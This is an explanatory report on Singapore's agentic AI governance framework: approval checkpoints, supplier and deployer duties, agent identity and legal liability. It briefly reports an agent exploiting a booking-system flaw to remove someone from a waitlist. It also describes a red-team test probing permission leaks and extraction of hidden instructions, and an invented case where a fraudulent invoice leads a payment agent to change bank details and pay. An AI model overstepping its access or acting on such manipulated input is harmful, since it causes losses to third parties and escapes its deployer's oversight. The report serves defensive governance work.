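# Human accountability and approval checkpoints for AI agents in Singapore's guidance

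## What the framework is and what it says about human responsibility

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is a voluntary guide for organisations that want to use AI agents. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the guide in January 2026 and revised it in May. IMDA is the government agency in charge of the communications and media sector, and by law it also acts as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it are still responsible for what it does, even when it acts without a person controlling it.

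The 2026 guide addresses deployers, meaning organisations that use an agent, whether they build it in-house or buy it. This includes a company that switches on an agent supplied within a vendor's software. The guide's predecessor, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from the data protection commission (PDPC), did not cover companies that merely installed an update adding AI to ordinary commercial software. Agents often reach companies in much the same way. For example, IMDA's case study of the drug maker MSD describes how the company has to govern agents that arrive inside software from several outside vendors.

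The guide is voluntary, and members of Parliament have asked more than once whether that will change. On 6 May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it from a "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In a written answer, MDDI (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, called the document guidance, named no trigger, and said that it would keep monitoring with sector regulators how deployers put the principles into practice. Cai Yinzhou asked a similar question in August, and MDDI (2026) referred him to its July reply. In that reply, MDDI (2026) said that the need for regulation depends on how organisations deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry added that guidelines that do not require compliance at the outset can still give regulators useful feedback for later policy. The voluntary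 status may well be provisional, though the ministry has set no date or threshold for ending it.

### What counts as an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and the one above rests on features that most agents share. An agent differs from a chatbot in how it handles a request. For example, a chatbot asked to help six colleagues find an hour to meet will draft an email for you to send, whereas an agent with access to the office calendar will read the six diaries, pick a slot, book a room and send the invitations, then start again if somebody declines.

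The language model does the planning in such a system. The agent also has instructions that set its role, usually some memory of earlier exchanges, and tools that let it do things like read a calendar or send a message. Version 1.5 added controls and logging to these core parts. One of the controls is human approval, so IMDA treats the human approver as part of the agent's design from the start.

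IMDA distinguishes two properties that determine how much an agent can do. The first is its action-space, the range of actions open to it, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. An agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, cannot affect any other system. An agent with access to a company's own databases can do more, and still more if it can write to them as well as read them. The range is especially large for an agent that operates a computer and browser directly, since it can click and type to reach almost anything a person could.

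Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide for itself how to pursue its goal. It depends partly on instructions, since an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer choices than one told to use its own judgement. It also depends on how much people are involved. IMDA gives four levels of involvement, adapted from work at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. At the first and most cautious level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person and agent work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

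An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. A coding agent that may search and read any file without asking, but cannot change one, has high autonomy in a small action-space. Another may edit files and browse the web, but only with approval at each step, so it has low autonomy in a larger action-space. A checkpoint is a defined point at which an agent must stop until a person approves its next action. It therefore lowers the agent's autonomy without changing its action-space. Because IMDA defines autonomy partly by human involvement, an agent whose approver accepts every request without scrutiny is nominally low in autonomy but in practice acts with a high degree of it.

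An agent's action-space can also be wider than its deployer thinks. At an event in October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that had exploited a vulnerability in a gym booking system to remove another person from a waitlist, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The case is minor, but the person removed lost a place to software acting for someone else and could reasonably want to know whom to complain to.

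### From the 2020 framework to Version 1.5

Singapore had been giving advice on human involvement in automated decisions for several years before agents became common. The data protection commission launched a first general framework for AI in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. PDPC distinguished three arrangements in that edition:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person decides. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor settles on the diagnosis and the treatment.
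- **Human-over-the-loop:** a person supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens. The commission's example is satellite navigation, where the driver picks a route and can alter it on the way.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system carries out its decisions with no option of human override, as when an online shop suggests products to its customers.

To choose among them, an organisation was to place its decision on a grid showing the probability and severity of harm to the individual or organisation concerned. The commission gave the example of an online retailer that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little damage, since the customer decides whether to buy, so the retailer can leave people out of the loop whatever the probability of error. By contrast, Suade Labs, whose software helps banks analyse regulation, kept a human in the loop for the software's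 results because a wrong answer could seriously harm the banks and reading the results takes expert knowledge. It put a human over the loop for tuning the model, which had to suit users with different preferences about errors.

In a footnote, PDPC added other factors to weigh alongside probability and severity: the nature of the harm, whether it could be reversed, and whether it was feasible or meaningful to involve a person at all. It gave high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles as examples where a human in the loop would not work.

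Much of this remains in the guidance on agents. IMDA still assesses risk in terms of likelihood and impact. It lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that affect impact, and the agent's autonomy among those that affect likelihood. Reversibility, previously in the footnote, is now in the main list of risk factors.

The 2020 grid, however, suits a system that makes one kind of decision, such as which product to show or which diagnosis to suggest. An agent handling a customer's complaint may look up an order, check a policy, write an email and issue a refund, and it would be odd to supervise all four to the same degree. The older in-the-loop arrangement also assumed that the AI only advised, whereas an agent carries out the action itself once a person approves it. The deployer therefore mainly has to decide where in the sequence a person must step in, rather than choose a single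 mode for the whole system.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched Version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA asked for comments, and Version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

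Much of what IMDA added in that revision concerns accountability. It includes new suggestions for noticing when approvers have stopped paying attention, a more detailed breakdown of the companies behind an agent, and more on the job skills staff may lose when agents take over their tasks. The revision also added more than a dozen case studies, nearly all from companies. These companies are describing their own systems, and several, including Dayos, X0PA and Workday, sell agents. Their accounts are good evidence that a practice can exist in a working business, but much weaker evidence that it catches mistakes.

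No later version of the framework seems to have appeared by early November 2026. On 14 October, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, which AsiaOne described as guidance on assessing them before deployment. The ministry had said in January that such guidelines were in preparation, and they accompany the framework without replacing it. A revision looks likely at some point. On 7 October, the senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to adapt and strengthen its existing frameworks for more autonomous systems, as the journalist Elysia Tan reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026).

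### The four dimensions

IMDA arranges its advice under four headings, which it calls dimensions:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The deployer decides which tasks suit an agent at all, and limits the agent's tools, data and freedom at the planning stage.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The deployer settles who is responsible for what, inside the organisation and between it and its suppliers, and decides which actions must wait for a person's approval.
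3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** Engineers build limits into the system, test the agent before launch, release it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** The deployer tells the people who deal with an agent what it can do, and trains employees who work with one to oversee it.

IMDA intends deployers to go through these more than once, returning to the original risk assessment when they find an anomaly in monitoring.

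The framework's second dimension is human accountability, and IMDA gives three reasons why agents make it harder. Conventional software follows fixed logic, so an organisation can assign responsibility for each step in advance, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Several companies usually contribute to one agent, which makes it easier for each to assume that another is responsible. Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far, also becomes a bigger concern as agents grow more capable. IMDA's remedy is for the deployer to allocate duties explicitly and design oversight that is meant to work in practice, with approval at significant checkpoints, regular audits of the approvers and automated monitoring.

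The fourth dimension extends accountability to end users, the people who interact with an agent or use one at work. IMDA asks deployers to give users enough information to hold the organisation accountable, including a human contact for when the agent malfunctions or the user is unhappy with a decision. Users also have duties, such as double-checking all the information an agent provides, which is demanding for someone who uses the agent to save time. For employees who use agents to act on their behalf at work, IMDA recommends training on how agents commonly fail.

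The advice on identity, under the first heading, also deals with accountability. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Since a supervising agent cannot be held to account, the last option makes sense only if that agent is in turn tied to a person or a department. The senior minister of state Jasmin Lau ruled out holding agents themselves accountable when she spoke in Parliament on 4 November. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). She also told members that GovTech, the government's technology agency, was developing an internal registry of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

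### Staying accountable without watching everything

In its summary, IMDA says that people must remain accountable but acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". One reason is that an agent can take an unauthorised action and cause harm before any oversight mechanism detects it. Another is volume, because agents save people little work if someone has to check every step.

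The two statements are compatible only if accountability and oversight differ. Oversight means watching the agent, which an organisation can limit, while accountability means answering for the result, which according to IMDA stays with the deployer whether or not anybody was watching. A manager may therefore have to answer for an action that no person saw. This is defensible if people decided beforehand what the agent could access, when it had to stop and ask, and who would be there to reply. It is much less defensible if the organisation only names somebody as responsible after the event.

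In its May answer to Parliament, MDDI stated that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions take place without human review. Much therefore depends on a small number of approvals, and IMDA identifies two ways in which they can fail. One is automation bias, where an approver who has seen the agent get things right many times may stop checking. The other is alert fatigue, where too many requests or warnings reduce the approver's attention. The obvious remedies conflict, because sending more actions to a person for approval risks fatigue, while improving the agent until it seldom errs gives the approver less reason to look closely.

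## How responsibility is divided between companies and inside the deployer

Before a deployer can decide which actions need approval, it has to know who can set the agent's limits, who watches it and who can repair it. IMDA addresses these questions in section 2.2.1 of the framework, before its advice on checkpoints. IMDA starts from its central rule that the deployer and the people who oversee its agents remain accountable. It then discusses how a deployer can meet that rule when other companies have built most of the agent and several of the deployer's own teams help run it.

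Under the rule, the deployer has to answer to the people affected by a failure, even if a supplier wrote the faulty code. The deployer can give tasks to suppliers by contract, just as it gives tasks to its own staff, but this does not remove that duty. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can complain to the shop without having to find out whose model the agent runs on. Whether the shop can recover its loss from a supplier is a separate question for contract law and the courts.

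### The companies behind an agent

IMDA sketches a chain of six roles. In outline:

- **Model developers** train the language model that does the agent's planning.
- **Platform providers** offer the software on which other companies build and run agents.
- **System providers**, or app developers, make the finished agent or the application that contains it.
- **Tooling providers** supply the connections through which an agent reaches other systems, such as a bank's payment interface or a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.
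- **The deployer** puts the agent to use.
- **End users** deal with the agent or use it in their work.

In January, IMDA's version 1.0 showed only five roles in the chain. It grouped companies that offer a platform for building agents with companies that sell a finished product as an online service, and called them all "agentic AI system providers". Version 1.5 separates the two. A platform provider cannot know whether its customer will build an assistant for booking leave or an agent that moves money, but a company selling a finished payments agent knows what the agent is for, because it has chosen the agent's instructions, tools and default limits. The deployer should therefore ask the seller how the agent treats a doubtful invoice, and ask the platform provider how it keeps the hosting secure.

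For a fuller list of the parties, IMDA refers readers to *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the research organisation FAR.AI. The paper gives an example of how three companies might divide the security work. The model's builder has to keep it free of faults such as data poisoning, where somebody tampers with the training data to plant bad behaviour. A second company supplies the tools for building and running agents and looks after the infrastructure. The company using the agent is responsible for the data the agent takes in and for the agent's privileges. Each company controls only part of the system, so none can guarantee the security of the whole.

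In that example, the company using the agent seems to build it itself from a model and a platform. A company that buys a finished agent also depends on the system provider for much of what the agent reads and does. Version 1.5 at least adds a separate box for that provider, though IMDA does not list duties for it.

One company may hold several of these roles. Any organisation that develops an agent and uses it is both system provider and deployer. Tencent makes language models, and its cloud business built CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use. If CodeBuddy runs on a Tencent model, the group is model developer, system provider and deployer. Ant International, a payments company, uses other companies' models but has its own software for building agents. Its employees describe a task in plain language and confirm the proposed procedure, which the software converts into code.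 An employee who does this has designed part of the agent as well as using it, and can hardly blame a separate product team if the procedure was wrong.

A company's role can also differ from one agent to the next. MSD, for example, develops some agents itself and receives others from vendors. A deployer in that position has to work out the chain of responsibility separately for each agent, including who can change the agent and who would notice a fault.

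### What a deployer should get from its suppliers

IMDA asks deployers to set out each party's obligations in their contracts or in the supplier's terms and conditions. It names security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection as points to consider. For an agent that processes invoices, the security terms might set a deadline for the supplier to report a breach. A performance guarantee might set the share of invoices the agent must match correctly on an agreed test, and the data terms might forbid the supplier from using the invoices to train its models. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reassess whether the deployment is still within its risk tolerance.

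A contract is of limited help, however, if the deployer cannot see what the agent does. IMDA added a passage on this problem in Version 1.5, under the name of third-party opacity. A deployer may not know what information a vendor's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how the vendor stores and uses the data. In January, IMDA had only suggested considering whether the product had adequate security features. Deployers should now require suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how they handle data, and should ask for technical features and evaluate them. IMDA gives these examples:

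- **Scoped keys.** A key is a credential that lets one program use another. A scoped key opens only certain functions, so an agent could read invoices with it but not create payments.
- **Per-agent identity tokens.** Each agent has a credential of its own, which allows the deployer to tell its actions from those of other agents and of staff.
- **Logs of tool calls and access history.** These record which tools the agent used and which data it opened.

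The technical features are more useful than the paperwork in one respect, because the deployer can test them. A supplier's description of its agent may be incomplete or out of date, but the deployer can try a scoped key on a forbidden function and see whether the system refuses. Logs allow a similar check afterwards, if somebody reads them and the supplier cannot alter them.

Where the features are missing, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building one in-house, or narrowing the agent's use, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. A vendor that cannot supply logs of tool calls might be acceptable for an agent that summarises public tender notices, but would be a poor choice for one that edits payroll records. In Version 1.5, IMDA also added a supplier's involvement to the factors that make harm more likely, because it can reduce what the deployer sees and controls. A bought-in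 agent should therefore rate as riskier than the same agent built in-house.

Suppliers vary in how much they disclose without being asked. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under headings that include autonomy and control, evaluation and safety, and records what information developers do and do not publish. It was compiled partly because basic questions, such as who is developing the most impactful systems, had no clear answers. A deployer could use an index like this to prepare questions for its supplier, but it would still have to ask about its own configuration. A large customer may get answers under a confidentiality agreement that the public does not.

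MSD reduces its dependence on those answers by confining vendors' agents to their own platforms by default, according to IMDA's case study. For example, an agent supplied with a personnel system can work on that system's records but cannot carry them into a separate finance system. Each vendor has tested its agents within its own software, but an action that crosses into another vendor's system may not have had the same testing, and standards for connecting such systems are still immature. The restriction limits how far a mistake can spread while MSD keeps the benefit of approved uses.

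This arrangement is attractive because MSD can enforce it without knowing how each vendor's agent works. But an agent can do serious damage without leaving a vendor's finance platform if the platform contains the invoices, the supplier records and the means of payment.

GovTech applied the same advice about missing safeguards to the coding agents it bought, restricting their use until it had the controls to allow more. In October 2025 it gave Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode to its own employees for use on non-critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to MCP servers. Meanwhile it built central logging and a way to connect to approved servers, and then began extending access to developers in other agencies.

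### The duties of teams inside the deployer

Even with a good contract, someone inside the deployer has to read the logs and set the limits. IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide the work among four groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Board members, senior executives, department heads | Set the goals for using agents; decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach; set the approach to risk and the route for escalating problems |
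| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Define the agent's design and requirements; build, test and monitor it; plan any phased release; educate users |
| Cybersecurity teams | Security officers and specialists, penetration testers | Set baseline safeguards and secure templates; model likely threats; attack the system regularly to find weaknesses |
| Users | Employees who use an agent's output for the organisation's purposes | Use agents responsibly; attend training; follow policy; report faults promptly |

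IMDA asks all of them to keep up with the technology so that the organisation can adapt its rules when, for instance, agents that operate a whole computer become available. The table also assigns the most consequential choice, whether an agent may make payments at all, to the right people. This is a business decision, and an engineer should not have to make it while configuring the software.

IMDA says the table is only an illustration, because organisations differ. It fits a company that builds its own agents better than one that buys them. A buyer may have no product team and would then need someone else to test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. The four groups leave out the lawyers and purchasing staff who would negotiate with suppliers, as well as any separate risk or compliance department. The people who approve an agent's actions may be users or managers, but they have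 no group of their own, so a deployer that copied the table unchanged could easily fail to appoint any.

PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, has adapted the idea to a particular system. Three agents, working mainly in sequence, draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. An employee specifies the sections required. The agents then gather and synthesise source material and draft the text from templates that PwC maintains. The firm divides responsibility as follows:

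1. **The use case owner** confirms that the business needs the system and that it suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it properly.
2. **The technology risk management team** helps to assess security, compliance and other risks. It advises on controls over the models and tools, on access rights and on the sources of data connected to the system.
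3. **The AI Factory**, PwC's internal development team, designs and maintains the system and its safeguards. It also watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates, so that users do not have to.
4. **End users and subject specialists** check the drafts for accuracy, completeness and consistency with PwC's methods, and approve them before anybody relies on them.

PwC's main improvement on the general table is to make one role, the owner, responsible for an application, whereas "key decision makers" could mean a whole board. The risk team advises the owner but does not take over that responsibility, so an owner who ignored its advice would have to explain why. PwC has also assigned the job of noticing when the model changes, which is easy to overlook because a model developer can release an update without the deployer doing anything.

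The arrangement suits a drafting system, where a mistake has no effect until after a specialist has read the draft. An agent that sends money would need someone to review each payment before it was made, because approving the finished report would come too late. The case study is PwC's own description and gives no figures for how many errors the reviewers find. It is useful mainly as an example of how to document who does what.

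Even when each agent has an owner, nobody may be responsible for how the agents affect each other. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. The support manager and the finance manager could each be satisfied with their own agent while customers are promised refunds that they never receive. Somebody senior to both managers would have to decide which agent takes priority.

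### Linking an agent's action to a person

To hold the right people accountable, a deployer must be able to tell which agent acted and on whose authority. Organisations do this for employees by giving each of them an account with particular permissions, and IMDA extends the practice to agents. In January, IMDA said an agent's identity might need to be linked to a person, department or supervising agent. In Version 1.5, it recommends such a link for every agent. The identity should also be unique and cryptographically verifiable, meaning that another system can confirm it mathematically.

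IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a specified person, along with any authority that person delegated to it. For example, an agent might book a meeting room for its department and later send an email on behalf of a manager. If the log contains only the agent's name, nobody can tell whether the manager had authorised the email.

As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. Otherwise, a junior employee who is not allowed to open salary files could get them through an agent. IMDA also recommends that an agent have only the access its task requires, for a limited time or session, and that it generally be unable to pass its authority on. These limits are necessary because a person's own permissions can be too broad for an agent. A finance director may have access to every account in the company, but an agent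 checking one bill for her does not need it.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, gives an example of a narrow delegation. Before each monthly pay run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may access, which contribution rates apply, what expenses it may allow and the maximum total it may transfer. The company's hardware blocks anything outside those terms and logs the attempt. If the agent paid too much without exceeding the maximum, the director would at least have a precise record of what she had authorised.

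A deployer also needs to check that the limits hold in practice. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test an internal agent that answers questions about the company's business. Knovel used seven user accounts with access to different parts of the company's data, and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several turns. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the replies with those that authorised users received. This is a good way to test the rule on permissions, because an agent with wide access of its own could reveal information that the user could not open directly. The testers also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

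IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems do not handle all of this well. They are generally designed for accounts that each belong to one person and have permissions that seldom change. An agent may serve several employees with different permissions, and it may create other agents to do parts of a task. If one of those agents makes a payment, the deployer needs to trace its authority back through each step to the person who started the task. IMDA says the technical solutions are still developing and offers its recommendations as good practice in the meantime.

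Even a perfect trace would not settle who was at fault, because the person whose authority an agent used may have given a sensible instruction that the software carried out badly. Linking an agent only to a department is even less useful, since a department can have fifty members and a manager who has just left. *Securing Agentic AI* mentions a more definite practice, naming a human "owner of record" for each agent, among the security measures it reports as helpful.

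GovTech's planned registry of agents and responsible officers would apply a similar idea across government. Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026) reported in June that the registry would track agents' ownership and activity. It was part of AI Assistant Desk, a personal assistant intended for about 150,000 public officers, some of whom were already testing it. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, described a layer of rules that would stay in place even if the government added or replaced outside AI tools. The rules could, for example, stop an agent from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. The registry was still in development in November, when Jasmin Lau spoke about it in Parliament.

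Such a registry supports IMDA's recommendation that organisations issue agent identities from one central system. IMDA is concerned about "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management, and a registry lets an organisation find and remove agents it no longer needs. To keep the registry accurate, agencies would have to update the responsible officer whenever someone changed jobs. It would still miss any agent that an officer had installed without permission.

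An internal registry also does not help an outsider who meets an agent. Lau was responding to Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament who proposed a national registry, similar to Singapore's digital identity system Singpass, where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it may do. Lau did not commit to one and said the government would first learn what works in industry, as The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reported. IMDA, GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google are exploring whether the internet's domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also identify agents. The four companies demonstrated a version in October, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*.

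AsiaOne reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with financial institutions and AI companies on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a payment goes through. The system would also keep auditable records. This could be valuable to a deployer because the verification would happen at the moment of payment and outside the agent.

### A wrong payment, traced through the chain

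An invented case shows how these duties fit together. A furniture importer with forty employees subscribes to an agent that pays its bills. A software company sells the agent as an online service, built on a platform and a language model from two other firms. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them with orders in the importer's accounts and pays them through the bank. It receives a fraudulent invoice for $18,000 in the name of the importer's regular timber merchant, with new bank details. The agent finds a matching order, changes the merchant's bank details in the accounts and sends the money.

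The importer's managers could have prevented the loss when they decided what the agent was for. The agent needed to read suppliers' bank details to make payments, but not to change them. The managers could have allowed only a member of staff to change those details, and set a limit above which the agent could not pay by itself. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for a person's approval, so the managers should also have decided who would approve payments and when.

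Whoever introduced the agent should have tested it on realistic invoices, including some with altered bank details, and started it on small bills. In a firm of this size, that person may be the finance manager, with no product team to help. The importer's security adviser should have anticipated invoice fraud, a familiar crime, and checked that the agent could not act on a changed account number. An accounts clerk who noticed the change had a duty to report it, but it would be unfair to blame her if nobody had told her that the agent could edit supplier records.

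The system provider knew that customers would use its product to pay bills, so it should have told the importer that the agent could change bank details and what checks the agent made first. It should also have provided a way to switch that ability off and a log showing when the agent had used it. If the importer never asked about this, both companies fell short. If it asked and the provider gave a false answer, the importer did much of what IMDA recommends and has a strong complaint against the provider, but it still has to deal with the timber merchant, who has not been paid.

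The other suppliers were less directly involved in the mistake. The bank, as a tooling provider, could have offered a key that allowed payments only to accounts the importer had already confirmed. The platform provider should have kept the service secure and preserved the logs. The model developer could have trained the model to resist manipulation better, but the developer did not know about this importer or its timber merchant. *Securing Agentic AI* also warns that no current measure can guarantee that a model will resist manipulation. It recommends human review and ordinary security controls elsewhere in the system, such as checks on the data an agent reads.

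Giving the agent a proper identity would make the investigation much shorter. The log might show that the agent was acting for the finance manager, who had authorised it to pay approved suppliers up to $20,000, and that it changed the account number two minutes before paying. If the finance manager was not allowed to change bank details herself, somebody had given the agent more authority than she had, contrary to IMDA's rule. If the agent had been using the accounts department's shared login, the importer might not be able to tell whether the agent or a clerk had made the change.

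The case would be less simple if the agent used to query new bank details but stopped after the provider switched models. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review, but the importer cannot review a change it does not know about. IMDA does not list notice of updates among the contract terms to consider. The importer would still have been wise to ask for it, because it has no equivalent of PwC's AI Factory to detect the change.

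### Whether deployers can carry the load

The importer has the longest list of tasks in this case and probably knows less about agents than any of its suppliers, so one could object that the framework gives the most work to the party least able to do it. A firm of forty people is unlikely to negotiate performance guarantees with a large software company, which will usually offer every small customer the same terms. The firm may not know what a scoped key is, so it will not notice that the product lacks one. *Securing Agentic AI* similarly notes that there are so many security recommendations that organisations struggle to work out which ones apply to them.

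A separate IMDA discussion paper on legal responsibility gives this objection some support, noting that people with limited bargaining power would face practical difficulties in bringing a claim. Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents* explains that contracts can also make weaker parties worse off, if a stronger party disclaims most of the liability and leaves them to bear it. A small deployer that followed IMDA's advice to clarify its contract might learn only that the supplier accepts very little responsibility.

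The alternatives are also easier for large organisations. *Securing Agentic AI* says that few companies have the resources to train models and build agents from scratch. It also cites 2025 MIT research in which AI tools bought from vendors succeeded about 67% of the time and tools developed in-house about 33%. Those figures measure business success rather than safety, and they do not show that any particular firm would fail. Still, a company that lacks the expertise to assess a vendor's agent will probably not build a safer one itself.

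The government does not expect its own staff to manage in this way. Biometric Update reported Tan Kiat How as saying that officers cannot all become experts in hosting, authentication and cybersecurity to try out an idea. He wants the standards built into the platforms they use. GovTech is therefore developing GovHarness, a shared system for building and running agents that includes common safeguards and evaluations. It is meant to turn the framework's principles into technical requirements for the public service. The furniture importer's finance manager has much the same problem as a public officer with no security training, but her company has no equivalent of GovTech to build these safeguards for it.

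Josephine Teo told Parliament in October that the authorities seek information and access to models from the most advanced AI developers where appropriate, but do not require it. She argued that a rigid requirement could lead companies to cooperate less, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. Her answer did not concern what suppliers owe their customers, but a small business has little chance of obtaining disclosure by insisting on it if a government hesitates to do so. Tan encouraged private organisations to deploy agents with care and welcomed greater responsibility from leading developers, as CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* reported, but neither statement created a duty.

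There is still a good case for starting with the deployer. The importer decided to let software pay its bills, and it benefits from the time saved. It knows who its suppliers are and what it has ordered, which even a careful model developer could not know. It can also refuse the agent permissions without anyone's cooperation. MSD confined its vendors' agents without needing the vendors to redesign them, and the importer could have withheld the power to edit bank details just as easily if the product had such a setting. Without that setting, the importer could have let the agent prepare payments and kept the bank login for its staff.

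Keeping one party answerable also protects people outside the chain. If responsibility lay with whichever company had caused the error, the timber merchant might have to wait while five firms argued over technical evidence that the merchant could not see. The deployer is better placed to pursue those firms, even if its own position is not strong. The framework is a guide for deployers, so it addresses most of its recommendations to them, but this does not imply that suppliers have no responsibilities.

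These arguments justify holding deployers responsible for their own choices, such as what an agent may do and who must approve it. They are less persuasive about information that only a supplier has. A deployer cannot disclose a weakness it does not know about, and telling it to demand disclosure achieves little if the supplier can refuse. IMDA's advice to narrow the agent's use in that situation is sensible, but it depends on the deployer recognising that information is missing.

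A standard disclosure form for agents, or products with narrow default permissions, would help small deployers more than further advice on negotiation. Lau has said that the government will introduce common standards where industry cannot fill the gaps itself. She was speaking about agent identity, but the same reasoning would apply to what suppliers tell their customers. For now, a small firm that gets no clear answer about an agent can at least deny it access to the firm's bank account.

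## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm

A deployer can be accountable for an agent's mistake without being liable for it. Being accountable means having to explain what happened and put it right, while being liable means that a court can order compensation or a regulator can impose a punishment. IMDA's framework assigns accountability, but it is voluntary guidance and so cannot create a rule on liability. The furniture importer should resolve the problem with its unpaid timber merchant, but the framework does not settle whether the importer can recover its $18,000 from the company that sold it the agent.

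At the launch in January, Josephine Teo was asked who would be liable if an agent carried out a task wrongly, and said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She added that consumer protection laws apply however a company provides its service. In May, Cai Yinzhou asked whether the government was considering strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for harm that language models cause despite reasonable precautions. MDDI (2026) answered that the courts can apply existing contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and that it would keep studying whether there were gaps.

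IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) discusses these gaps in the most detail. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) reports that it was published on 20 May, the same day as Version 1.5. The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, who often disagreed. Their views are informed opinion and do not bind a court. Several participants work for companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, though they did not speak for their employers.

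### The laws that apply already

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about a discount on bereavement fares, the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. The decision does not bind Singapore's courts, but IMDA's working group also took the view that people and companies are responsible for what they do through AI.

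Contract law is the simplest route for anyone who has a contract. The importer ordered the timber, so it would ordinarily still owe the merchant the price, even if it chose its agent carefully. The parties can also agree in advance what happens when an agent makes a mistake. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while its staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days. But ordinarily only the parties can enforce a contract, so a stranger harmed by the agent cannot rely on the provider's promises to the deployer.

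The stranger would probably have to claim in negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. Singapore courts decide whether there was a duty by considering whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the parties' relationship was, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The Court of Appeal set out this test, now settled law, in the 2007 case *Spandeck Engineering*, but it is still unclear how the test applies to agents.

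The Unfair Contract Terms Act and the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act restrict, in certain cases, a business's use of disclaimers in its terms and conditions to avoid these claims. Customers might also be able to challenge misleading statements about what an AI service can do, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*. Protections written only for consumers would not help the importer or its timber merchant, because both are businesses.

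Under the Personal Data Protection Act, which a regulator enforces, an organisation must protect personal data with reasonable security, use it for limited purposes and report serious breaches. If a clinic's agent sends a medical report to the wrong person, the clinic could face an investigation and a financial penalty, even if the patient never sues. The Act applies to the organisation whether a clerk or an agent sent the report.

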